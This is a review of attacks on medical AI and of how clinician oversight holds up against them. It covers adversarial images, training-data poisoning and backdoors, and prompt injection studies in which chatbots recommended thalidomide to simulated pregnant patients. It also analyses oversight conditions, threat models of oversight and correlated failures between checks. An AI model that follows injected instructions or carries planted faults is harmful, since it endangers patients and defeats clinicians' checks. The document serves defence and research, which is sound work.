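# Keeping clinicians in charge when medical AI is under attack: safeguards and evidence

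## What a clinician's check on AI is, and what an attack does to it

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to advise on, document or carry out part of a patient's care. It may read scans, answer a doctor's questions, or write notes and orders. All of it makes mistakes, so hospitals and regulators rely on clinicians to review its output and overrule it when it is wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend this kind of review (Toro-Tobon, *Clinician in the loop*, 2026). Regulators and hospitals do some of the checking centrally, but *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) observes that a large share of it falls to the individual provider.

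When AI software accidentally misreads a shadow on a scan, a radiologist can notice the error and correct the report before it goes out. It is much less clear that this check works when someone has deliberately altered the AI, its data or its instructions, because that person can design the attack to get past the clinician.

### Where the clinician comes in

An oversight point is a step in care where a clinician can inspect, accept, change or stop what the AI proposes. Which step that is depends on what the software does.

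In image reading, the AI scores a scan or marks a suspicious area, and a radiologist looks at the same scan before signing the report. This check usually happens just before the output reaches the patient's record, and *Clinical AI in Radiology* describes radiologists reviewing and editing AI output at that stage. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of PI-RADSAI, a system that assesses MRI scans for prostate cancer. The radiologist can confirm, modify or reject its assessment, and can draw on patient information that the algorithm does not have. These are fairly good conditions for a check, because the radiologist has a definite output to examine and can see the scan next to it.

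The check is less clearly defined when a doctor converses with a large language model (software that is trained on huge amounts of text and replies to what a user types). The doctor describes a case, asks what the diagnosis might be, and then asks follow-up questions, with each reply building on the earlier ones. The doctor doesn't sign off on any single output. Oversight happens just before the doctor acts, and the software may not mark that moment. German trainees in general practice, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, mostly placed responsibility at that point. "I make the decision," one of them said. Some also described fluent, plausible replies as a possible source of bias, and three recalled a case in which the output had come close to swaying them strongly.

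AI agents take steps in care themselves, such as drafting a prescription, ordering a blood test or changing a dose. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, describes a 2023 randomized trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose physicians adjusted the dose in the standard way. If an agent only drafts orders, the oversight point is the clinician's signature. If it also places them, there may be no oversight point unless someone builds one, such as an approval gate, a technical block that stops an AI-proposed action until an authorised clinician approves it. Without an oversight point, the clinician learns of the order afterwards, from the chart or the patient.

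An override happens when a clinician rejects or changes an AI output and the system carries out the clinician's decision. If a doctor disagrees with an insulin dose after the pump has delivered it, that is not an override, because the system can no longer withhold or change the dose.

### Authority, detection and control

People often say that the clinician "stays in charge" without specifying whether they mean that the clinician has the final say in law, can tell when an output is wrong, or can stop its effect. Any one of these can be true without the others.

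Legal texts separate the parts of human oversight, at least on paper. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act separately lists staying aware of over-reliance, interpreting an output correctly, deciding to disregard or reverse it, and halting the system with a stop button or similar means. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* likewise distinguishes reviewability, intervenability and override, and adds that a clinician's mere presence does not amount to oversight.

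In an example from Toro-Tobon, an endocrinologist examines a thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious of malignancy. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. Rejecting it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and justifying the decision not to do a biopsy, and facing liability if the algorithm turns out to be right. The endocrinologist has full authority to decide, but that authority doesn't help determine whether the nodule is cancer. Deliberate deception widens this gap between having authority over an AI and being able to detect its errors. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 225 physicians and a chatbot that sometimes had secret instructions to mislead them.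 It concludes that expertise and decision-making authority alone cannot keep such systems safe.

A clinician could also notice an error but be unable to stop it. A night nurse might see that a dose is ten times too high but lack permission to cancel the order, or a consultant might have permission but be using software that cannot recall what it has sent. This is presumably why *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, calls for oversight staff to have the technical means to deactivate a system as well as the authority. If a hospital gives them only the authority, the result may be what *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* calls a "nominal human checkpoint", which satisfies procedure but leaves the algorithm's influence largely unchanged.

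Most attacks on clinical AI leave the law alone and leave the cancel button alone too. They go after detection.

### Four kinds of attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) provides the standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning, sorting them by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker wants. Four kinds matter most in patient care.

An **adversarial image** is an image altered on purpose to make an AI model misread it. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which a model classified benign moles as malignant after researchers added specially computed noise to the pictures, or even just rotated them.

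How much a clinician can do about an attack depends on what the attacker changed. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) describes three cases. If the alteration is too faint to see, an expert may easily catch the error because the AI's answer does not match what the image plainly shows. If the attacker substitutes a different image, the clinical notes and the patient's earlier scans should reveal the swap. An alteration to the diagnostic content is harder to catch. Zhou and colleagues built software that inserted cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and removed it from mammograms of women who had cancer. The radiologist and the AI then base their diagnoses on the same false image, so they may well agree, but their agreement is no evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

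**Data poisoning** means corrupting the examples a model learns from so that it later gives wrong outputs. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital network whose radiology AI starts to miss early lung cancers, mostly in certain demographic groups. An insider had added about 250 corrupted images to a training set of a million (0.025%) during routine data contributions, and nobody notices for years. In a poisoning attack like this, the tampering is over long before a clinician uses the model. The patient's scan and the software's licence are both genuine, and the fault is in what the model has learned. Abtahi and colleagues argue that standard validation cannot distinguish the poisoned model's wrong answers from legitimate ones.

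In a prompt injection attack, someone slips instructions into text that a language model reads, and they change what it does. This works because the model receives its developer's instructions and the material it has to work on as one stream of text. The injected instructions may come from the person typing, or from a document or other outside resource that the model consults. NIST calls the second kind indirect prompt injection. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* extends the idea to models that interpret medical images, where the image itself can carry the hidden instruction. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026) reports tests with simulated pregnant patients in which injected instructions led chatbots to recommend drugs known to cause fetal abnormalities. Anyone reading only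 the reply would have seen the recommendation but not the injected instruction.

An attacker can also make the AI unavailable. NIST uses the term "availability breakdown" for attacks that do this through the machine learning itself, and leaves attacks on the surrounding computer platform to ordinary cybersecurity. The distinction hardly matters on the ward, because clinicians lose the AI either way. For example, a physician guiding emergency care from a distance could lose decision support in the middle of a call. In a survey of that field, *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine*, participants feared that constant reliance on AI would erode physicians' skills and leave them helpless in a system failure.

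Unlike the other attacks, loss of service usually leaves the clinician with nothing to detect. The clinician instead has to continue safely without the system, an ability that *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* counts as part of meaningful oversight. Other attacks also lead to loss of service more often than one might expect, because a hospital that discovers a poisoned model will probably switch it off. It then needs a downtime procedure, a rehearsed way of working when its computer systems are unavailable or untrusted.

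### Why an attack is not just another error

NIST excludes ordinary inaccuracy from its taxonomy of attacks. The distinction matters because ordinary errors are not aimed at the clinician. They occur when, for example, a hospital buys a new scanner or its patient population ages, and the model performs worse as a result. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* (Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat, 2021) describes the usual remedy, which is to compare a sample of the model's live outputs with human labels and raise an alarm when performance drops below a set threshold. Such monitoring can detect ordinary errors because they accumulate and lower the model's measured performance.

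An attacker can target one patient while barely changing a model's overall accuracy. Suppose a model reads 10,000 scans a year and gets 95% of them right, making 500 errors. If an attacker causes one more misdiagnosis, in a patient of their choosing, the model makes 501 errors and its accuracy falls to 94.99%. No threshold alarm will catch that drop. Such selective attacks are technically plausible. NIST describes targeted poisoning, which changes a model's predictions on a small number of chosen samples, and backdoor poisoning, which makes a model misbehave only when an input contains a particular pattern.

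An attacker can also choose when to strike. Accidental errors happen at quiet times as well as busy ones, and at quiet times someone may be able to check twice, but an attacker can wait until staff are overloaded. Abtahi and colleagues describe a scenario in which poisoned records distort the allocation of intensive care during a crisis, when nobody has time to audit anything, though they rate their confidence in this scenario as low.

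The attacker's most useful choice may be which mistake to plant. Accidental errors are sometimes absurd, which makes them easy to catch. The German trainees had met contradictions and invented references in the output of language models. An attacker has no reason to leave such clues. In Abtahi and colleagues' lung cancer case, the missed tumours resemble well-known disparities in care, so they raise no immediate alarm. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of attacks in ophthalmology, reports a related argument from Finlayson and colleagues that experts will struggle to notice changes to images that are already hard to diagnose. Format also matters. Business Today's *AI models more likely to accept medical misinformation* (2026) describes a test of 20 models, which accepted nearly 47% of the errors planted in hospital notes but only 9% of those in Reddit posts. That study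 was about misinformation in general, but an attacker could also choose to plant a false recommendation in a hospital note.

A clinician does not need to recognise an attack to stop its effects, because rejecting a wrong dose protects the patient whatever caused the error. However, an attack does change which checks deserve trust.

### Checking against something the attacker cannot reach

Verification means checking an AI output against evidence other than the AI's own account of it. Asking a chatbot to explain its recommendation or reading the confidence score next to a diagnosis is not verification. Such explanations and scores may still be informative in a system that hasn't been compromised, but an attacker who has compromised it may have shaped them along with the answer.

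Verification is only as reliable as the evidence it uses, so it requires an independent source, meaning information that an attacker who controls the AI cannot also alter, such as a repeated measurement. Whether a source is independent depends on what the attacker can reach. Last year's mammogram is a useful comparison if someone has tampered with today's image on its way to the AI, but much less useful if that person has access to the whole image archive. A new exposure on a machine outside the attacker's reach, or a biopsy, remains a useful check in both cases. A medication list that the AI has summarised is not independent of the AI, but the patient's own answer to "what are you taking?" usually is.

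Clinicians who have an independent source may still not consult it or believe it. Even careful doctors can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgment. The researchers had not expected to see this effect so clearly in experienced clinicians. A deliberate attack makes automation bias more dangerous, because a system that has been right for two years has earned some trust, and an attacker who takes control of it inherits that trust.

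### Why one kind of study cannot settle the matter

Researchers cannot ethically attack AI that is treating real patients, so controlled studies simulate attacks with test images or a chatbot that researchers have instructed to be hostile. No patient depends on the answers. These studies can show that clinicians miss a certain kind of manipulation under certain conditions, but not how often anyone attempts it or how the same clinicians would behave with a real patient.

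Hospitals can count how often doctors reject an AI's advice in routine care, but these counts seldom involve an attack on the AI itself, and a high rejection rate may only mean that the alerts are poor. Cyberattacks on hospitals do show how staff cope when the computers go down, but working without AI is a different problem from working with one that gives false information. Laws and professional guidance establish who should be in charge, but they are not evidence of who is able to be.

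Threat analyses partly fill this gap, but Abtahi and colleagues state that their own scenarios are projections, not documented incidents. In 2019, Kelly and colleagues could still call adversarial attacks on medical AI "somewhat theoretical". The shortage of recorded cases since then offers little reassurance, because a successful poisoning attack of the kind Abtahi and colleagues describe would look like a run of missed cancers in a hospital's records.

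## Theory: the conditions a clinician's check must meet to survive an attack

Laws and ethical guidelines often call for "effective" or "meaningful" human oversight of AI without settling what that takes. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition based on the view that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. A person can reliably reduce a risk only if they know about it and know what to do (epistemic access), have an action available that would work (causal power), can carry it out (self-control), and want to (fitting intentions). Sterz and colleagues define oversight as effective if and only if all four conditions hold.

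Legal authority is part of the paper's definition of oversight (someone supervises a system, usually with the authority to influence it), not one of the four conditions. The conditions determine how much that authority achieves. The paper's examples come mostly from factories and university admissions, but the conditions also apply easily to a hospital ward.

### The four conditions on a ward

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to make the decision. Suppose an AI tool recommends a dose of a blood thinner. To check it, the doctor needs to know the patient's weight, kidney function and other drugs, roughly where the tool tends to go wrong, and what will happen if she declines the recommendation. She needs only enough knowledge to recognise a dangerous dose and correct it. An attacker can take this knowledge away by changing the kidney result in the record, so that she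 does the check properly and still gets the wrong answer. An attacker can also change the model, so that what she has learned about the tool's weak spots is out of date.

Sterz and colleagues point out a related gap in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. The article requires that overseers be able to interpret a system's output but doesn't mention the input, which can be just as important to understand. This omission may matter little in an ordinary malfunction, but it is more serious in an attack because the attacker may have changed the input.

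Causal power means being able to make a relevant difference. If an AI agent wrongly cancels a patient's antibiotic, the nurse who notices needs a way to restore it before the next dose is due. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to do something, such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the human's actions by default. An attack could create a pseudo-option on the ward by making the nurse's screen show the antibiotic as restored while the pharmacy still sees a cancelled order. In an outage she also loses control over the software, but if she knows the system is down, she can telephone the pharmacy. An override that the software allows only for a split second is as useless as a broken button, because nobody will press it in time.

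Self-control means being able to choose any of the available actions and follow through. People lose it when they are severely sleep-deprived, intoxicated or having a seizure, and Sterz and colleagues add the case of a monitoring job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. A junior doctor clicking through the night's fortieth AI alert at five in the morning can lose self-control in the same way, even though she knows what the alerts mean and has a working button for rejecting them. An attacker could cause this by flooding the ward with false alerts.

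The last condition, fitting intentions, is that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. A bribed employee fails it, but ordinary incentives can also weaken it. Suppose a hospital requires doctors to write a justification when they reject the AI's advice but not when they accept it. Sterz and colleagues expect that some people who doubt they can explain themselves well will let the output stand rather than file such a report. An attacker could then get bad advice accepted without bribing anyone, by making it tedious to argue against. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the four conditions to job design and suggests that satisfying, motivating work makes good intentions more likely, but it concedes that designers may be unable to stop an overseer who has bad ones.

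The definition is slightly circular, because it says an overseer has epistemic access if she knows enough to reduce the risk, which is part of what it was meant to explain. Sterz and colleagues say the vagueness is deliberate, because different settings need different amounts of knowledge and control. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree but leave open how much is enough, and they say it will take considerable empirical research to sort out which working conditions help or hinder which of the four requirements. The definition is most useful as a list of separate ways in which a check can fail. For example, training doctors to spot bad advice does not fix a button that no longer works.

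Sterz and colleagues also hold that a person who meets the definition's first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk, though they caution against reading this as a legal standard. By that account, a doctor is not morally responsible for missing a cancer if an attacker has left them no way of knowing that the scan is false. People in the overseer's position seem to judge themselves in a similar way. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. This finding is about how people judge their own part in a failure, and doesn't show whether they would have caught the error.

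### Oversight as something to protect

If a clinician's check is a safeguard, someone who wants to harm patients has a reason to attack the check itself. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as if it were a computer application and applies threat modelling to it. In this standard exercise, security engineers draw how data moves through a system, mark where access rights change, list what needs protecting, and ask what an attacker could do to each item. Most of the team are at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, and two members, Kevin Baum and Markus Langer, also belong to the group behind the four conditions.

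Their diagram has six parts: the users, the AI system, its overseers, the overseers' software, the overseers' superiors, and an outside advisory body. Users send inputs to the AI, receive its outputs, and can report problems directly to the overseers. The AI sends its results and operating data to the overseers, who can send back corrections or a shutdown command. The overseers pass the AI's data to their software, which returns decision support. They report to their superiors, who give them instructions. The advisory body supplies guidelines.

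A privilege boundary is a place where data passes between parties with different rights, and Ditz and colleagues extend those rights to include the right to intervene. They identify five boundaries. Users have one with the AI and one with overseers, and overseers have one each with the AI, their superiors and the advisory body. For a clinician, the boundary with the AI is probably the most important, because she needs greater rights than the software. If an attack gives the AI rights equal to hers, it may be able to overwrite her interventions, which would remove her causal power.

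The list of assets that Ditz and colleagues want to protect goes beyond ordinary cybersecurity. It includes the overseers' login credentials, sensitive user data (patient records, in a hospital), and the standard security properties of confidentiality, integrity and availability. It also includes epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. A security team that adopted the list would have to check whether the doctors still understand what the AI is doing, as well as whether the server is running.

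The threats fall into six standard classes: impersonating someone, altering data or software, performing forbidden operations that are hard to trace, reading confidential information, making a system unavailable, and gaining unauthorized rights. Tampering erodes epistemic access because the overseers' understanding of how the AI behaves no longer matches its actual behavior. Loss of service can deprive them of both decision support and the means to intervene. Coercion threatens their self-control, and bribery threatens their fitting intentions.

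Ditz and colleagues' classification of stolen credentials as an attack on self-control is doubtful. They reason that somebody else now controls actions that the system attributes to the overseer. But a doctor whose password has leaked can still decide and act as she did before, although the hospital can no longer tell her decisions from an intruder's. The distinction matters in practice because a hospital protects a doctor's self-control with sensible shifts and fewer pointless alerts, but protects her identity with better logins.

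Ditz and colleagues' worked example is an eye clinic that uses AI to read retinal scans and suggest diagnoses and treatments. Their "AI system" includes the scanner, the imaging software and the stored images as well as the model. The doctors' own software can highlight the parts of the image that drove the AI's decision, add statistics, or show the raw scan differently, but it works only from images and results that the AI system supplied. An attacker who controls the AI system can therefore shape almost everything the doctor looks at. The consultation with the patient is a separate flow of information, which they call an important oversight signal. In their diagram, it is the only source of information about this particular patient that stays independent when the AI system is attacked. If the scan shows advanced disease at the centre of the retina but the patient reads small print comfortably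 with that eye, the doctor has a reason to repeat the scan on another machine. The consultation is much less useful for early disease that the patient hasn't noticed.

The eye clinic has two further weaknesses. If the clinic's network fails, the scanner can still run on its own for emergency examinations, but Ditz and colleagues say that doctors could not oversee those examinations effectively. The doctors also oversee the same AI they use. A doctor who relied on a wrong output has a motive not to investigate it, because she may expose her own mistake. Ditz and colleagues recommend several layers of oversight, run by different people.

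Encryption, network monitoring and the other technical defences that Ditz and colleagues propose need engineering tests. Their threat model shows where to look, but it doesn't include estimates of how likely each attack is or how much damage it would do. They say that anyone applying the model to a real clinic should make those estimates and extend its list to the clinic's own equipment.

Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, approaches the same problem from software security and also counts human comprehension among an attacker's possible targets, alongside a system's instructions, evidence and delegated authority. One example is a security update to an automated insulin delivery system. Tests may show that the update has closed the security hole without showing how the device now behaves when the patient's glucose is low or a sensor is noisy. A clinician who approves the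 update because of those tests has real evidence about the security fix, but not about the device behavior she cares about.

### What one check leaves behind

The conditions say when a check can work. How much harm gets past it is a matter of multiplication:

harmful decisions = wrong AI outputs × share of them that the clinician accepts

In an invented example, an AI makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 of them are wrong. The clinician rejects 60% of the wrong ones, which leaves 8 harmful decisions. After an attack, the AI gives 200 wrong recommendations, and the clinician rejects only 50% of them because the attacker has chosen plausible ones. That leaves 100 harmful decisions. The hospital could add a second check that normally catches 80% of the errors reaching it.

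| Invented case, 1,000 decisions | Wrong AI outputs | Left after the clinician | Left after the second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 20 | 8 | no second check |
| Attack | 200 | 100 | no second check |
| Attack, second check uses independent data | 200 | 100 | 20 |
| Attack, second check reads the same altered record | 200 | 100 | 100 |

Most of the extra harm comes from the increase in wrong recommendations. If the clinician had kept rejecting 60% of them during the attack, 80 harmful decisions would have remained, so the drop in her rejection rate to 50% accounts for only 20 of the 100. To hold the harm at its normal level of 8, she would have to reject 192 of the 200 wrong recommendations, or 96%. Telling her to be more careful is unlikely to achieve that. A control that stops wrong recommendations from reaching her, or a second check that works, could prevent far more harm.

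A lower rejection rate need not mean that the attacker has fooled the clinician more often, either. A rejection counts only if she notices the error, decides to act on it, and acts in a way that takes effect. If she notices 80% of the errors, acts on 90% of those, and the system carries out 70% of her corrections, the rejection rate is again about 50%. This is the four conditions in another form. *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, a review that includes a healthcare case study, criticises the term "over-reliance" on similar grounds, because several mechanisms can produce behaviour that looks over-reliant and training aimed at one may miss the others.

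The formula leaves out the errors a clinician makes when the AI is right. A doctor who rejected everything would have no harmful acceptances at all, and the hospital might as well switch the tool off. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, give a fuller version for a reader of mammograms with a computer aid that marks suspicious features. Considering only women who have cancer, they write:

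P(reader misses) = P(reader misses, given that the aid is right) × P(aid is right) + P(reader misses, given that the aid is wrong) × P(aid is wrong)

They then divide the cancers into easy and difficult ones and give illustrative numbers. On easy cancers the reader misses 14% when the aid is right and 18% when it is wrong, so the aid makes little difference. On difficult cancers the figures are 40% and 90%. Making the aid ten times less likely to fail on easy cancers, which are 90% of the total, lowers the overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same improvement on the difficult 10% lowers it to 17.1%.

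Strigini and colleagues were advising designers, but an attacker could use the same calculation to do more harm. If an attacker made the aid fail on 100 easy cancers that it would have marked correctly, the reader would miss about 4 more. If the 100 cancers were difficult, she would miss 50 more. The harm is more than twelve times greater for the same number of wrong outputs, so a single average acceptance rate can badly understate the effect of a selective attack. This is an extrapolation from made-up numbers, and Strigini and colleagues give two reasons to be careful with it. The gap between 40% and 90% may arise partly because the hardest films are too difficult for both the reader and the aid, whatever the aid marks. A large change in how often the aid fails may also change how much the reader trusts it.

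Everything above would still hold if the 60% and 50% were 90% and 85%, or 30% and 5%. Only experiments that give real clinicians wrong advice can measure how often they reject it.

### Why checks have to fail separately

The last two rows of the table differ by 80 harmful decisions, although both include a second check. In the first, the second check uses something the attacker hasn't altered, such as a new measurement, and catches 80 of the 100 errors that got past the clinician. In the other, it reads the record that the attacker altered. The recommendation fits the false record, so the check passes it, as the clinician did. The 80% catch rate was correct for ordinary errors, but it doesn't apply when the check relies on the altered record.

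Even without a shared false record, two checks can miss the same cases. Strigini and colleagues express this with one extra term:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses) + covariance

Covariance here measures how far the cases that are hard for one check are also hard for the other. In the invented case, the clinician misses half of the 200 errors and the second check misses a fifth, or 40. With zero covariance, one tenth of the errors, or 20, get past both checks. If all 40 errors missed by the second check are ones the clinician also missed, the covariance adds another tenth, and 40 harmful decisions remain. If the clinician caught all 40, the covariance is negative and no harmful decisions remain. Strigini and colleagues point out that having a reader and a computer examine the same film separately does not make the covariance zero, because a murky film can be difficult for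 both.

The classic evidence for this comes from software. Engineers had proposed having separate teams write versions of a critical program and using the majority answer, on the assumption that the versions would fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, with instructions not to discuss it among themselves, and in 1984 the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Six versions never failed, and the other 21 were each right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed together. When asked which parts of the problem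 had been hardest, the students gave strikingly similar answers.

Supporters of the method objected, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing their work. Butler and Finelli of NASA later went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs, no experiment can show that separately written versions fail independently, and that the other arguments for assuming independence are too weak.

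The experiment shows that having people work separately does not guarantee that their errors will be independent. But it tested programs written by students in the 1980s, with no attacker, so it can't be used to estimate how much a clinician's errors overlap with those of a particular second check, such as a radiologist's with a second AI model's. Researchers could in principle measure that overlap for ordinary errors, because clinical checks fail much more often than flight software. The measurement would be a poor guide to an attack, though, because an attacker can pick the cases on which both checks fail.

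A hospital can look for the dependence an attacker is most likely to exploit by tracing where each check gets its data and who can change that data. This dependence is easier to find than the kind Knight and Leveson uncovered, because it doesn't take a million tests. Dykstra applies this reasoning to AI and concludes that two models with the same prompts, tools, data sources and organisational incentives offer redundancy without real separation. An AI should not control the tests, logs or approval rules that others use to judge it. Dykstra thinks separation can be useful without being perfect, but should be stronger where an action has greater consequences.

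In the blood-thinner example, even a careful pharmacist will approve the dose if he checks it against the altered kidney result, and so will a second AI model that reads the same record. A fresh blood sample would expose the false result, as long as the attacker cannot also change what the laboratory reports. Because the test requires another blood draw and an hour's wait, a hospital will have to decide which doses are dangerous enough to justify it.

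## Laboratory attacks on medical AI models

The harm that gets past a clinician depends partly on how many wrong outputs reach her. Researchers can estimate that number in a laboratory by attacking a model and counting its unsafe answers. No clinician takes part in these tests, so they don't measure whether she would catch those answers.

### Prompt injection

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether injected instructions could make chatbots recommend unsafe treatments. The team, from Asan Medical Center in Seoul and other Korean institutions, wrote 12 scenarios in which a patient asks a chatbot for advice. In one, the patient is pregnant and has nausea, and the attack tries to make the chatbot recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects. In others, the attack promotes the opioid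 oxycodone for a cough or dental pain, or red ginseng for diabetes, where an ineffective remedy could delay proper care.

The researchers ran each scenario three times on each of three small commercial models, producing 108 conversations with an injection, and ran another 108 without one as controls. The models gave unsafe recommendations in 102 of the injected conversations (94.4%) and 4 of the controls (3.7%). Korea JoongAng Daily reported the 94.4% figure next to the total of 216 conversations, which makes the number of successful attacks look twice as large as it was.

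| Model | Unsafe recommendation after injection | Still present in the follow-up advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |

The attack failed only against Claude 3 Haiku, which refused to recommend thalidomide all three times and resisted three of the six attempts to obtain oxycodone for a cough.

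Before the chatbot gave its follow-up advice, the simulated patient asked whether the treatment was safe. The follow-up advice still included the unsafe recommendation in 75 of the 108 conversations (69.4%), so questioning the same chatbot again is a poor way to verify its advice. The attack doesn't account for all of these cases. In the opioid scenarios, half of the injected conversations and 28% of the controls still contained inappropriate advice at that point.

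Some successful attacks may be easy for a clinician to catch. Most doctors would presumably reject a recommendation of thalidomide for a pregnant woman, but a busy doctor might well let a mildly bad suggestion pass. The attack worked every time in the scenarios that the team's clinicians rated as moderately harmful, all of which involved red ginseng. Lee and colleagues also note that recommendations tailored to the patient are hard to distinguish from a model's normal behaviour.

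In October 2025 the team attacked three flagship models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, by simulating malicious code in the patient's browser that changed the patient's message on its way to the model. They tested only the thalidomide scenario, five times per model. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug all five times and Claude 4.5 Sonnet four times. In the remaining Claude run, the injected content appeared and the model then corrected itself. None of the models recommended the drug in the controls.

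Five successes in five attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 50%, so this experiment is too small to rank the models. It does show that their safeguards could fail on one of the best-known drug dangers. Developers have since released newer models, and Lee and colleagues warn that updates may change how vulnerable a model is.

### Poisoned training data

This kind of injection affects one conversation, whereas a poisoned model can mislead clinicians about every patient who fits the attacker's pattern. Abtahi and colleagues combine measurements of such attacks with projections about hospitals, which are not equally trustworthy.

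Abtahi and colleagues tabulate experiments from other laboratories in which 100 to 500 corrupted examples were enough to plant a hidden fault. The models misbehaved on 60% to 95% of inputs containing the attacker's trigger, depending on the type of model. Most of these experiments used standard research datasets or simulations, and only some used medical images.

Abtahi and colleagues found that an attack's success depends on the number of corrupted examples, not on their share of the training data. An attack on an image model needs roughly 200 to 400 corrupted examples, whether the model was trained on 10,000 pictures or a million. They attribute this to repetition. A model usually goes through its training data three to five times, so 250 corrupted examples give it 750 to 1,250 exposures to the planted pattern. The clean examples repeat just as often, but they presumably do little to correct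 the fault because they rarely contain the trigger. If the finding holds for clinical data, a hospital can't protect its model simply by collecting more scans.

The projections cover eight hypothetical attacks on health care, with expert judgements of how long each would take to detect. A poisoned pneumonia detector might go unnoticed for six to 12 months, and a poisoned system for allocating donor organs for three to five years. Abtahi and colleagues rate their confidence as medium for five of the scenarios and low for three. They gave none a high rating, which they reserve for scenarios that health care studies directly support.

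Researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of text for training language models. Replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data with medical misinformation significantly raised the risk of harmful answers, and the most popular open-source benchmarks failed to detect the problem. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) reports a similar result for an attacker who can edit the finished model. Changing 1.1% of the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, planted false medical facts without hurting its performance on other biomedical tasks. Either model could therefore have scored well on tests a hospital ran before buying it.

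### False recommendations in hospital notes

An attacker who can write in a patient's record may not need to tamper with the model. In the *Lancet Digital Health* study that Business Today described, researchers inserted a single fabricated recommendation into each of a set of real discharge summaries, and the models accepted nearly 47% of these errors. The Straits Times' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* reports that the models accepted about 32% of the false information across all the material, which also included Reddit myths and 300 short scenarios written by physicians. OpenAI's GPT models were the least susceptible, while others accepted as much as 63.6% of the false claims.

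If someone adds a false dose to a discharge summary and an AI copies it into a referral letter and a patient leaflet, the three documents will agree, but the letter and leaflet don't independently confirm the dose.

The models were also more likely to accept a false recommendation when a user claiming to be a senior clinician endorsed it.

### Deference to people who sound like doctors

In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such claims separately. They gave three models 308 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, along with a supposed clinician's answer. Two of the models, Qwen3.7-plus and Claude Sonnet 5, date from 2026. The table shows how often each model switched to the clinician's answer when the two disagreed.

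| Who disagreed with the model | GPT-4o | Qwen3.7-plus | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical student | 2.0% | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| Domain specialist | 12.8% | 5.8% | 14.4% |
| Physician with a claimed record of nine correct out of nine | 18.8% | 9.0% | 16.6% |

The models received only a claim about the physician's record on the nine earlier cases, not the cases themselves. With that claim, Claude Sonnet 5 changed 11.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones, compared with 1.6% when it had no information about the physician's record. When the physician was right, the same claim led the model to correct 69.5% of its own errors, but the model had no way to distinguish physicians who deserved deference from those who did not.

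A good argument influenced GPT-4o more than professional rank did. GPT-4o corrected 58.0% of its errors when a medical student gave the right answer with reasons, and 36.4% when a specialist gave it without reasons. Fabricated reasons changed the AI's answer from correct to wrong in about 30% of cases.

The models gave less weight to correct answers from people of low rank. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5 were slightly less accurate when a medical student gave them the correct answer than when they were given no opinion. On a ward, the most junior team member may be the one who notices that a dose has changed, and a model like this may give too little weight to her report.

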